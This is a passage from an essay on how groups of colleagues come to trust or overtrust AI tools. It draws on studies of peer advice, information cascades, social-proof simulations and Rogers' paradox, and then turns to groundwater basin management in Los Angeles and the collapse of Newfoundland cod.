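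Sharing experience also took a lot of work. One developer stayed up until seven in the morning preparing a video about a single project. Many posts left out the settings that others needed to reproduce a result, and one developer regarded disputed claims that nobody could verify as misinformation. Practical reports were hard to find among general arguments about whether AI would take people's jobs. Writing a good report is another provision problem. One feature in the mock-ups would have saved effort by automatically recording the moments before and after a suggestion, but participants worried about exposing confidential code. Purchasing staff would have the same worry about a supplier's contract.

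Cheng and colleagues recruited people who already used these communities, and 15 of the 17 interviewees were men. The researchers asked developers how their trust had changed but did not test whether those developers later accepted more correct suggestions and fewer wrong ones. The study therefore explains how users' reports might improve calibration but does not show that they improve it.

### What people post on Reddit

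Forum posts show what users share without being asked. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 122,506 posts about AI, written between April 2022 and February 2025, from 80 Reddit communities, most of them for people who make images and other creative work. The researchers read a sample of 900 conversations closely, then had a language model sort the whole collection into themes. Its sorting matched theirs about 81 per cent of the time.

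More than half of the discussion was about getting the tools to work. People asked how to combine two models, why a face came out wrong or whether a tool could do a certain job. In most periods, only around 4 to 7 per cent of the discussion concerned what the models could and could not do, which is the part most relevant to calibration. Of the 125 such conversations in the close reading, 46 reported limitations, 23 reported strengths, and the rest tested what a model could do or discussed how models work.

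Liu and colleagues counted twice as many reports of limitations as of strengths, but these counts reflect what people found worth posting and don't measure how often the tools failed. The researchers put posts that showed off finished images in a separate category, and people presumably post the images they are proud of. They also note that experienced creators tend to post less, and that Reddit may make requests for help more visible.

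Some communities make posts more useful by using an automated comment to ask for the prompt when somebody posts an AI-generated image or a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The prompt is part of the information that the developers in Cheng's study lacked, and adding it takes the person posting only a few seconds.

### Learning from colleagues, and hiding AI from them

Colleagues know each other's work, which should make their reports easier to interpret than a stranger's. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in law, accounting, research, marketing and other fields who used generative AI at work at least once a week. A software architect learned at a weekly meeting that Copilot could write unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code works. A copywriter said people learned a tool's weaknesses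 faster when several of them tried things and shared the results. But much of what the interviewees shared was about new uses for the tools, which can spread adoption without improving anyone's judgement of the answers. An accountant, whose case is closer to the purchasing office's problem, sometimes asked colleagues or a more senior person to confirm what the AI had told her.

Other interviewees kept their AI use to themselves. A social media manager used AI to repair a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't mention it. The colleague thought he was a genius, and he liked being the person people came to for help. A trainee solicitor stayed quiet because older colleagues looked down on AI, and a cybersecurity engineer did so because her employer's AI policy was still a draft. Some had nothing to hide but assumed nobody would care. A professor of digital business said she wouldn't discuss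 AI at a coffee morning, just as she wouldn't discuss Google or Excel.

Xia and colleagues distinguish concealment from what they call critique, in which people rewrite AI output because it is bland or wrong for the purpose. Interviewees took pride in this rewriting, and it often improved the work. But both practices remove the signs of AI use. The colleague with the spreadsheet learned neither that AI can repair formulas nor that hers came from a source that sometimes makes mistakes. The social media manager gained standing by keeping quiet, whereas a farmer on a Valencian canal gained it by reporting what he saw.

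It is hard to say how many people hide their AI use. Xia and colleagues cite a survey in which 53 per cent of employees did not disclose their AI use to their employers, and research in which people reported up to 40 per cent less AI use for themselves than for others. That gap may partly reflect people overestimating how much others use AI. Hiding AI use can be sensible. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who disclosed using AI, even when the quality of the work was the same.

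AI may also remove occasions for colleagues to talk. Chow and colleagues asked 248 office and other knowledge workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI, and to say how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help. Participants said they would be less likely to ask after working with AI, especially when brainstorming. The effect was weaker when colleagues could see the AI use in a shared workspace. The experiment measured intentions in imagined situations, so people in real offices may behave differently. The researchers also cite early evidence that students with access to generative AI ask classmates and instructors for help less often. Each question that the accountant no longer asks is one fewer chance for somebody to notice that the AI was wrong, though an overloaded reviewer might welcome fewer questions.

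Field evidence on teams is thin. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a workplace experiment that compared employees with many close coworkers who also had an AI assistant to employees with few such coworkers. Even in the group with more access, only 37 per cent of close coworkers had the assistant on average, so according to the paper the experiment may have been unable to detect effects on teams.

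### Experiments on what peers do and think

If the ten colleagues see that everyone uses the tool for contracts, they may do the same because others do, which is known as social proof. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, tested how a common practice changes people's feelings about relying on AI. Their 245 participants read about a new consultant who could consult either an AI tool or a senior analyst, and who had noticed which one the others usually consulted. The consultant chose one, and the client disliked the resulting report. Participants then rated how much they would regret the choice on a five-point scale.

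Choosing AI rather than the analyst raised regret by 1.14 points when most people in the story consulted the analyst, but by only 0.62 points when most people used AI. Whether the new consultant had been watching colleagues or a superior made no significant difference. The story ended badly in every version, so the experiment could not show whether participants would have told good advice from bad.

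Kornowicz and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by Alexander and colleagues in which seeing others use an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. If that holds in the purchasing office, hearing that everyone uses the tool for contracts could influence a newcomer more than hearing that it gets 30 per cent of renewal dates wrong.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) measured overreliance and underreliance in a set of experiments. In the first, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. For each review, they saw an AI model's answer, which was right for 15 reviews and wrong for 5. Some participants also saw the opinion of another person, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers chose these peers by how often their judgments matched the AI's.

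The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| How often the peers agreed with the AI | Fall in overreliance (*d*) | Rise in underreliance (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Seeing a peer's opinion made people accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. The harm applied to 15 reviews and the improvement to only 5, although the improvement looks larger in the table. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. When a peer disagreed with the AI, participants became less likely to follow the AI, whether or not it was right.

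However, the peers may not have deserved much attention. A peer who agreed with the AI on only 6 of the 20 reviews could have been right about at most 11, the 6 they agreed on and the 5 the AI got wrong. The AI was right about 15. Someone who knows contract law would give better second opinions on contracts, but the experiment does not show what happens when people can consult an expert.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, it made little difference whether participants believed the second opinion came from a person or from another AI model. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions. In the third experiment, with 336 people, those offered a peer's opinion saw it only if they asked. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the peers mostly agreed with the AI. This result is less secure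 than the others because it concerns people who chose to ask. It tentatively suggests that the office would do better to encourage unsure people to ask questions than to attach a second opinion to every answer.

Lu and colleagues tested second opinions on individual cases, not information about where a tool tends to fail. The peers in their study also hadn't seen the AI's answer, whereas an office colleague often has and may just repeat it. A closer test of the office's list of known failures, which none of these experiments ran, would show one group a record of errors by type of task and another group only how many colleagues accepted the answers, then compare which answers each group accepted.

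### Stories, tallies and old advice

Until somebody runs such a test, there is reason to doubt that swapping stories alone will produce good calibration. In a hypothetical month, the office asks the tool 500 questions about delivery terms and 500 about renewal dates. The tool gets 10 of the delivery terms and 150 of the renewal dates wrong. The delivery errors are absurd, such as a seaport in a landlocked country, so colleagues spot five and tell everyone. The wrong renewal dates look like any other dates, and colleagues catch only three. The office hears more stories about delivery terms, although the tool gets renewal dates wrong fifteen times as often.

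A tally would correct this. For the colleague who found 15 errors in 50 renewal dates, the true error rate is probably between about 19 and 44 per cent. If she finds one error in 50 answers about delivery terms, the rate there is probably below about 11 per cent. These estimates are imprecise, but they would be enough to show that renewal dates need more checking. The answers must be chosen at random, because picking the suspicious-looking ones would bring back the bias in the stories. The tally must also include correct answers, which people wouldn't bother to mention in conversation.

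Even a good tally goes out of date when the model changes. Large forums start discussing new models quickly. Liu and colleagues counted 17 conversations about what models can and cannot do in the month before ChatGPT's release and 285 in the month after. A group of ten coworkers cannot expect that much testing, and they may not know that the company has changed the model. If each entry in their tally gives the date, the model version and the prompt, someone can at least repeat the test.

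Outdated warnings are easier to notice than outdated reassurances. If the tool has become better at renewal dates, the office wastes time checking them, but the people checking will see that the errors have stopped. If the tool has become worse at delivery terms, colleagues who stopped checking them may not find out until a delivery goes wrong.

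## How copying colleagues can replace checking

A newcomer to the purchasing office notices that nobody looks up delivery terms any more. She may reasonably conclude that somebody tested the tool on them and found it reliable. But her colleagues may have drawn the same conclusion from watching one another, in which case the habit is based on very little testing. Economists have modelled this kind of copying since the early 1990s, and a 2026 simulation applies the idea to AI output. Most of this work is mathematical, so it shows what can happen under stated assumptions but gives little evidence of how often it happens in real offices.

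### How a cascade starts

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models in which people choose in turn, and each person can see what earlier people chose but not what they knew. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the simplest version with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol.

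Suppose the three work in the purchasing office and have to decide whether to accept the tool's renewal dates unchecked. At the outset, accepting them is as likely to be the right policy as the wrong one. Each colleague's private impression of the tool is right 70 per cent of the time.

Ann goes first and accepts because her impression is good. Bob can infer what Ann thought. If his own impression is also good, he accepts. If it is bad, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he accepts. Carol has a bad impression, but she knows that Ann's was good and that Bob's probably was. Weighing all three, she puts the chance that accepting is right at 57 per cent, so she accepts too. She would have accepted whatever her own impression was, so the next colleague learns nothing from her choice. He is therefore in the same position as Carol, and so is everyone after him.

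In an informational cascade like this one, people do best by ignoring what they privately know, so their choices stop adding to what the group knows. With these figures, the first two colleagues start a cascade 79 per cent of the time. The cascade that eventually forms is right about 75 per cent of the time, hardly better than one person's impression. If all ten colleagues had shared their impressions and gone with the majority, they would have been right 90 per cent of the time.

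In Banerjee's version, people choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which is right, and some people have no information. Groups can settle on a wrong option in this version too. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite empirical evidence. Patients on a waiting list turn down good kidneys because earlier patients did, and in a field experiment, financial professionals in Chicago followed other people's mistakes instead of their own information.

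These cascades are fragile. Everyone involved knows the cascade is based on the impressions of one or two people, so a small amount of public evidence can end it. A tally of fifty renewal dates would be far more than enough. The order in which people choose also matters. Suppose Ann chooses first, her impressions are right 71 per cent of the time, and everyone knows she is slightly better than the others. Bob and the rest then always follow her, so the group is also right only 71 per cent of the time. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in order from most junior to most senior. An office could likewise ask the colleague with legal training to speak last.

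### When everyone has read the same AI answer

Ann, Bob and Carol formed their impressions separately, but colleagues who consult the same AI answer share a source before anyone chooses. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a source to the 1992 model. Each user in the new model sees an AI credibility label and the verdicts of earlier users, and judges whether a news story is true.

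If users think the AI is at least as accurate as their own impressions, the first user follows it and so does everyone else. Ten matching verdicts then provide no more evidence than the AI's single answer, and an outsider who counts them as ten independent opinions will be far too confident.

Following the AI may still be the best policy. Suppose the colleagues' own impressions are right 70 per cent of the time and they all see the same AI answer. If they always defer to the AI, the group is right as often as the AI is. If they give the AI less weight than their own impressions, early doubters can overturn its wrong answers but sometimes overturn right ones too. Such a group ends up right 89 per cent of the time when the AI is right and 62 per cent when it is wrong, according to the formulas of Lu and colleagues.

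For delivery terms, where the tool is right 98 per cent of the time, deferring to it gives the right answer in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 88 per cent when the doubters stay involved. For renewal dates, where the tool is right only 70 per cent of the time, keeping the doubters involved is better, by 81 per cent to 70. The two policies do equally well when the tool is right about 84.5 per cent of the time. A single office rule about how much to defer would therefore be wrong for one of the two tasks, and colleagues need a calibrated sense of the tool's accuracy on each task to know which.

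Lu and colleagues compared the model with 480 sequences of judgments, each by 11 people. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time and unaided people were right about 51.5 per cent of the time, so a perfectly rational user would always have followed the AI. The average participant gave the AI about half as much weight as their own impression, but that was as much as they gave the verdicts of three or four earlier people combined, or about six when they saw the AI's label before forming a view. A minority gave the AI more weight than their own impression. When the AI was wrong, the groups that saw its label reached the right answer well under half the time.

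In simulations, showing different users different AI predictions helped the crowd stay informative. An office could similarly have a few people ask another company's model the same question, although this would help less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

### When a failed search reassures everyone

Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade*, found that letting people look for evidence can make one kind of wrong cascade more likely, even though it is the obvious cure for cascades. Their example concerns firms that use the same machine and wonder whether its design is faulty, much like colleagues who wonder whether a tool is unreliable. A check settles the question only if it finds an error, which proves the design is faulty.

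In the main example, there is a 50 per cent chance of a fault, and private impressions are right 75 per cent of the time. A search finds an existing fault half the time. Choosing the right action adds 1 to a person's payoff, searching subtracts 0.7, and proving a fault earns a reward of 2. Everybody sees who searched and what they found.

Suppose the tool is faulty and the first colleague suspects it. If she cannot search for the fault, she starts checking every answer, and the others copy her. If she can search, she does, and half the time she finds nothing. Her suspicion alone would have raised her colleagues' belief in a fault to 75 per cent, but after a failed search it is only 60 per cent. Two colleagues in a row with good impressions are then enough to make the whole office accept the tool.

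| | Nobody can search | Colleagues can search |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faulty, group wrongly accepts it | 7.7% | 14.2% |
| Tool sound, group wrongly distrusts it | 30.8% | 0% |
| Average of the two | 19.2% | 7.1% |

The option to search reduces error overall, but it nearly doubles the risk of collective overreliance on a faulty tool. That risk also depends on the size of the reward. In another of Cheredina and Lukyanov's examples, impressions are right two-thirds of the time and a search costs 0.2. If nobody can search, the group accepts a faulty tool 14 per cent of the time. If people can search but there is no reward, the figure is 22 per cent. A modest reward lowers it to 11 per cent, a somewhat larger one raises it slightly to 12.5 per cent, and an even larger one lowers it to 6 per cent.

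An office check could realistically miss half of all faults. If the tool gets 30 per cent of renewal dates wrong, a colleague who checks two of them will find both correct 49 per cent of the time. If she checks ten, she will find all of them correct only 3 per cent of the time. A report of no errors is therefore much more useful if it includes the number of answers checked.

### Accepting, checking or working alone

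In these models people copy because other people's choices carry information, but copying can also spread because it feels normal. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users who can copy each other for either reason. In each of 100 rounds, users face a task and choose whether to solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and check it.

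Each user keeps something like a running tally of how often the AI has been correct, partly correct or wrong. Trust is the share of correct answers plus half the share of partly correct ones. A user who checks an answer records it accurately. A user who accepts it unchecked adds a smaller amount to the tally and tends to record the answer as better than it was. The design therefore includes failures that users don't notice, because only checking reveals whether an answer was correct.

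The user then estimates what each option is worth, on a scale where a correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0:

- Solving alone is worth the user's own chance of success, minus the effort.
- Accepting is worth the user's trust in the AI, minus the small effort of using it.
- Checking is worth the chance that the AI is correct, plus what the user can gain by improving partly correct answers and by catching wrong ones and redoing them, minus the effort of using the AI and of checking.

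In an invented example, accepting an AI's answer is worth slightly more than checking it. A user's tally of the AI's answers is 70 per cent correct, 10 per cent partly correct and 20 per cent wrong. Partly correct answers count as half, so trust is 0.75. The effort of using the AI subtracts 0.05, and checking subtracts another 0.10. Accepting is therefore worth 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. Checking catches half the wrong answers, and the user can then solve 60 per cent of those alone. It also raises the average value of partly correct answers from 0.5 to 0.75. Checking is therefore worth 0.70 + 0.075 + 0.06 − 0.15 = 0.685. Solving the problem alone is worth 0.45 after subtracting the effort.

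Users usually pick the best option, but are more likely to pick another when the values are close. A parameter θ (theta) sets how consistently they pick the best one, and the chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power (θ × its value). With θ at 10, the setting Biswas mostly uses, this user accepts 51 per cent of the time, checks 44 per cent and works alone 4 per cent.

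Biswas then adds social proof. The value of accepting rises by *s* times the share of the user's contacts who accepted unchecked in the previous round. If *s* is 0.3 and half the contacts did so, the value rises by 0.15 to 0.85. The same user now accepts 83 per cent of the time and checks only 16 per cent, even though the user's beliefs about the AI have not changed.

### What happened in the simulations

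Before any copying, the quality of the AI and the difficulty of the task determine overreliance. Biswas scores it by counting each accepted wrong answer as 1 and each accepted partly correct answer as 0.5, then averaging over all tasks. The average was 0.03 for a good AI on easy tasks and 0.28 for a poor AI on hard ones. The copying experiments mostly use the hard tasks and the poor AI.

Sharing experience alone made users' levels of trust more alike but did not change the average. Overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 whether the network was random or had a few highly connected users. For example, three colleagues might trust a tool at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 when its real score is 0.4. If talking moves each of them halfway to the group's average of 0.6, their trust becomes 0.75, 0.6 and 0.45, and the average is still 0.6. If they keep talking, they all end at 0.6. All three then overrate the tool,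 and the colleague who started at 0.3 is further from its real score than at the start.

Average trust can shift when influential people share opinions instead of experiences. In Biswas's simulations, well-connected users who began with low trust reduced the population's final trust from 0.53 to 0.46 and overreliance from 0.30 to 0.27. Well-connected enthusiasts raised trust only slightly, to 0.55. When users shared the outcomes of their tasks, even extreme enthusiasts in central positions made almost no difference, which is one reason to prefer a colleague's record of results to their opinion.

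Social proof had a much larger effect. As *s* rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of tasks that users checked fell from 0.29 to 0.002 and overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52, even though neither the AI nor the users' skills had become worse.

Biswas next tried three remedies with *s* at 0.3. "Regret" in the table is the value users lose by not choosing the best available option.

| | Share checked | Overreliance | Regret |
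|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Users see others checking, strong effect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Social proof weakened by 40% | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Effort of checking cut by three-quarters | 0.12 | not given | 0.24 |

The comparison that makes visible checking look like the clear winner is uneven. Biswas gave visible checking a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of the social proof it had to overcome. At that setting, seeing all one's contacts check counts as much as the whole difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Weaker versions only partly restored checking.

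Making checking easier saved the user about 0.11 on a typical hard task, less than the 0.27 pull of social proof when nine in ten contacts accept AI output without checking it. It might work better where that pull is weaker. In Biswas's sensitivity analysis, the effort of checking is the strongest influence on overreliance when tasks are hard and the AI is poor.

Studies of individuals also favour making AI answers easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use such tools, found that features that do this had more reliable effects than other cues. A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far people followed its diagnostic advice. However, people who work alone in a study aren't exposed to the influence of colleagues that Biswas models, so these findings do not show which remedy would work best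 in an office.

### A tipping point that the full simulation lacks

To explain how copying could trap a group, Biswas reduces the choice to two options, accepting unchecked and being careful. Let *u* be the share of people who accept unchecked and *c* the advantage of being careful when nobody else accepts. The group is at rest when

*u* = σ(θ(*su* − *c*)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The more people accept, the larger *su* becomes, and the more people accept in the next round.

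With θ = 10, *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.3, the equation becomes *u* = σ(6*u* − 3). If 40 per cent of a group accept AI output unchecked at the start, the next share is σ(−0.6), or 35 per cent. A group that starts at 60 per cent moves to σ(0.6), or 65 per cent. Repeating the calculation moves the two groups further apart.

| Round | Group that starts at 40% | Group that starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
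| 2 | 29% | 71% |
| 3 | 23% | 77% |
| 4 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 12% | 88% |
| Eventually | 7% | 93% |

The groups have the same tool, people and reasons to be careful, and differ only in their starting points. A share of exactly 50 per cent would also stay steady, but the slightest disturbance would move it towards 7 or 93 per cent.

This trap occurs only under fairly special conditions. The product of θ and *s* must exceed 4, and at the values used here, the advantage of being careful (*c*) must lie between about 0.26 and 0.34. If *c* is 0.2, about 98 per cent of the group end up accepting output unchecked, whatever share did so at the start. If it is 0.4, only about 2 per cent do. Halving social proof (*s*) to 0.3 while *c* stays at 0.3 also removes the trap, and the group that had settled at 93 per cent would fall to about 6 per cent.

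The full simulation showed no such trap. Populations that began with high trust ended in the same place as those that began with low trust at every level of social proof, even when Biswas made users three times as decisive. Checking declined smoothly as social proof increased. Biswas attributes this to differences between users, chance, and changes in the advantage of being careful as people learn. Biswas therefore expects checking to fade gradually in practice, which a group may find harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

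The equation and the simulation both imply that close agreement in a group does not show that its trust is calibrated. Ten colleagues who all accept the tool's delivery terms without checking may have tested the tool earlier, may have inferred from one another that somebody did, or may just be following office habit. Their behaviour looks the same in each case, so somebody has to ask who last compared the tool's answers with the contracts and how many answers they compared.

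Biswas presents these results as hypotheses. The users are simulated, the AI's quality never changes, the network is fixed, and the settings aren't based on data from real users. The simulation does reproduce some known patterns, such as people losing trust in a poor AI once they check its answers. But it assumes that seeing others accept unchecked answers makes accepting more attractive. It explores how far that influence could go, but nobody has measured how strong it is in real workplaces.

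### Rogers' paradox

Cascades can leave a group with too little information, and copying can also leave it with outdated information. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) explored this with an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, which lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps put effort into finding out what works now, while others copy a member of the previous generation, which takes no effort.

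Copiers do well while they are rare, because nearly everyone they copy has recently checked the environment. As copiers become common, they more often copy each other, and their information gets older. If every individual copies, Rogers writes, "no one is monitoring the environment". In commons terms, the group has stopped monitoring the state of the resource.

Suppose that being right earns 1 point, that finding out for oneself takes away 0.3, and that 5 per cent of what people know goes out of date each generation. Those who find out for themselves always score 0.7. By Rogers' formula, copiers average 0.90 when half the population copies and 0.79 when 80 per cent does. Copying spreads as long as copiers score higher, until about 88 per cent copy and copiers also average 0.7. The population is then exactly as well off as if nobody could copy, a result known as Rogers' paradox. *Model 18*,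 an online tutorial that rebuilds the simulation, shows that copying does raise the average if the environment never changes.

The office's beliefs about its tool go out of date whenever the company changes the model, so the paradox may apply to them. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) describes those who find out for themselves as producers of information and copiers as scroungers, which closely resembles the free-rider problem in checking. But *When does selection favor learning from the old?* notes that culture raises a population's average success only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. Besides setting an example to copy, a colleague who tests the tool might do this by listing known failures, which would show the next tester where to look.

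Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, modelled a population with an AI system that learns from everyone and that anyone can consult for free. Adding the AI did not change the population's average success, even when users consulted it only if it was likely to do better than they would alone, although they then relied on it much less. Average success rose when users looked at the AI's answer first and worked the problem out themselves if it was unsatisfactory. The gain was smaller if each use of the AI made people a little worse at learning for themselves.

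*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) extends the argument to the case where what people write becomes the next model's training data. With the same costs as in the snerdwump example, people gain at first from asking the AI. Then fewer people find things out for themselves, the training data fill with copied answers, and the average returns to 0.7. As long as asking the AI is still worthwhile, it ends up right 70 per cent of the time, however much of its training text is its own output.

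The exact paradox arises only if everyone faces the same cost of finding out. When Le let costs vary from 0 to 0.6, the average rose from 0.70 without the AI to 0.84 with it, and the gains went to the people with the highest costs. Checking also solves the problem if it costs less than 0.21, which is 70 per cent of the cost of finding out from scratch. At a cost of 0.05, the average settles at 0.93 and the habit of checking is stable. This condition is hard to meet for renewal dates, because looking up the date in the contract is both the check and the original task, though a tool that gives the page number would help.

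Le and Biswas disagree about how much making checking easier can achieve, mainly because the users in Le's model respond only to effort and results, while those in Biswas's also respond to what others do. Le did not test the result with real users either. Which model better describes an office depends on how strongly people there are influenced by what their colleagues do.

### A field experiment

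Existing surveys can't measure how strongly peers influence students' use of AI. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that groups of students who used AI more also thought more of their peers used it. Their peers may have influenced them, or they may have assumed that others behaved as they did, and the survey could not distinguish between these explanations.

Biswas proposes an experiment that varies whether people see others' checked or unchecked use of AI and tracks how often they then check. Researchers could run it with 40 teams of ten who already use the same tool, assigning whole teams at random because teammates influence each other. Each week, some teams would see how many AI answers their members had accepted unchecked, and others would see how many their members had checked. A third group of teams would get a link from each answer to its source, which makes checking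 quicker, and a fourth would carry on as before. Other teams could get both the link and one of the displays, to test Biswas's prediction that making checking easier has little effect where unchecked use is visible.

To measure overreliance and underreliance, the researchers would need to check a random sample of answers against the original documents. They should also ask each person how often they think the tool is right on each kind of task, to see whether teammates' estimates become more accurate or only more similar.

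Members of a team tend to behave alike, so 400 people in teams provide less information than 400 people working separately. If a fifth of the variation in checking lies between teams, the sample is equivalent to about 143 people working separately, or about 36 in each of the four basic conditions. That would be enough to detect an effect as large as the ones Biswas simulated, but probably not a modest one.

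After three months, the researchers could switch the displays off. If checking dropped immediately, the displays had probably worked through social proof. If colleagues went on checking and complained about those who didn't, the teams would have turned the habit into an informal institution.

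## Commons whose condition or misuse is hard to see

A farmer on a Valencian canal can see how much water is left, can see the neighbour upstream wasting it, and knows that the waste will delay the next turn. Users of other commons may lack any of this information. They may not know the state of the resource, such as how many fish are left, or what other users are doing. They may also be unable to link conduct to harm, because they cannot trace damage to anybody or do not know how much use is too much.

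Groundwater pumpers in southern California had trouble with all three. Ostrom wrote her dissertation on one of their basins in the 1960s and returned to the subject in *Governing the Commons*. Several basins ended up well managed, but only after years of measurement and lawsuits.

### Pumping from basins nobody could see

A groundwater basin is a body of sand, gravel or rock that holds water underground. *Dividing the Waters* (Blomquist, 1992) studied eight basins in and around Los Angeles. In 1955, users in coastal Los Angeles County were taking 30 per cent more water than the local supply could sustain. They could do this for a long time without the basins running dry, because the basins held a large reserve.

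A well owner could measure the water level in his well, but a drop might mean a drought, a neighbour's new pump or heavy pumping miles away. Near the coast, seawater seeped into the emptying aquifer and spoiled the wells closest to the ocean first, whether or not their owners had pumped much.

California law encouraged people to pump more groundwater. Landowners above a basin shared the right to its water, while cities and water companies that piped it elsewhere could claim only the surplus. But anyone who openly took more than the surplus for five years could acquire a right to continue. Nobody knew how much a basin could yield, so nobody knew whether there was a surplus. The safest course was to pump as much as possible and keep records, since a pumper who held back might lose water rights to one who didn't.

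Raymond, a small inland basin where Pasadena was by far the largest user, was the first to escape this race. In 1937 Pasadena sued the other main pumpers, and the court asked state engineers to investigate. They estimated that the basin could safely yield 21,900 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) and found that pumpers were taking about a third more than that. After seeing this estimate, all but one of the parties agreed to stop arguing about whose rights came first and to cut back in the same proportion. In 1944 the court made the agreement binding on everyone, including the party that had refused to sign. According to *California's Groundwater Update 2003* (2003), Raymond was the first basin in the state where a court settled pumping rights this way, a process called adjudication.

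Agreement was harder to reach in West Basin, on the coast. It had hundreds of pumpers, and salt was already ruining wells when three water suppliers sued the rest in 1945. In 1952 the engineers reported that pumping would have to fall by about two-thirds to match the safe yield. The pumpers could not accept so large a cut, so they negotiated a smaller one. Their interim agreement of 1955 took effect only once the users responsible for most of the pumping had signed, so nobody had to cut back alone. A final judgment followed in 1961.

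The smaller cut still left pumping above the natural supply. Voters in West Basin and neighbouring Central Basin created a district that charged for each acre-foot pumped and bought imported water to refill the ground. The county also injected fresh water through a line of wells near the shore to keep seawater out. Central Basin's lawsuit went much faster, because its pumpers could copy their neighbours. They reached an interim agreement in 1962, the year the case began, and a final judgment in 1965.

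### The watermaster's figures

A judgment would have achieved little if nobody could tell who was obeying it. In all three basins the court appointed the state water agency as watermaster, a neutral official who records withdrawals and reports to the court. Pumpers metered their wells, and the watermaster checked the readings and published each party's withdrawals in an annual report. Pumpers could therefore check on one another, and knew that others could check on them. The reports gave them the same reassurance that Valencian farmers get from seeing their neighbors' fields. Ostrom found very high compliance.

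Blomquist's other five basins took different routes.

| Basin | How users tried to control pumping | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Raymond | Court judgment, 1944 | Pumping cut to the estimated safe yield; the court raised the limit in 1955 after a new study |
| West | Court judgment, 1961 | Smaller cuts, with imported water and injection wells making up much of the difference |
| Central | Court judgment, 1965 | Limits agreed within a few years, under the same watermaster as West Basin |
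| Main San Gabriel | Court judgment, 1973 | A watermaster board sets a safe yield each year and charges for pumping beyond it |
| Chino | Court judgment, 1978 | Limits by type of user, with charges to replace excess pumping |
| San Fernando Valley | Court judgment, 1979 | Limits after more than twenty years of litigation between Los Angeles and its neighbours |
| Orange County | No court limits; a water district charges for pumping | The district uses the charges to refill the basin |
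| Mojave River | An adjudication, abandoned in the 1970s | Overpumping continued; a later lawsuit produced limits in 1996 |

Blomquist writes that by 1980 users had brought pumping under control in most of the area's major basins. Court-appointed officials still oversee withdrawals in Los Angeles County's seven adjudicated basins, where UCLA counts more than 300 holders of pumping rights.

The Mojave case shows that good measurement is not enough. Its users had the same courts and could have had the same kind of engineers' report, but the water agency's territory was huge, small pumpers saw the lawsuit as a threat, and the attempt failed in local politics. Orange County managed without dividing up rights, but its district still needed to know how much each user pumped because it charged by the acre-foot.

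The successful basins also had help that many commons lack. The state supplied engineers, the courts could bind people who refused to sign, and pumpers who cut back could buy water from the Colorado River. Blomquist's publisher was an institute that promotes self-governance, and Ostrom supervised some of the research, so the book's favourable view of local control deserves some caution. Critics quoted in the book preferred a statewide programme and pointed to the roughly one in ten California basins where users were still taking too much water. Still, the users started the lawsuits, negotiated the cuts and designed most of the rules, while outsiders mainly supplied facts and enforcement.

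### Cod off Newfoundland

In July 1992 the Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, putting about 30,000 people out of work. Many fishing villages there had long-standing rules. In Fermeuse, for example, fishers reserved certain grounds for particular kinds of gear and drew lots for the best places to set cod traps. These rules prevented quarrels and dealt with what fishers could see, such as where a neighbour had put a trap, but they did not limit the total catch. A village would have struggled to work out such a limit, because the cod moved between the bays and the offshore banks, where trawlers also caught them.

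The government did set a limit, using stock estimates that relied partly on the trawlers' hourly catch. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, explain why this measure can fail to warn of a crash. Better equipment may keep catches high, and some fish gather in dense schools that remain easy to find as their numbers fall. Rose and Kulka (1999), in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries*, found that catch rates for northern cod rose while the stock declined.

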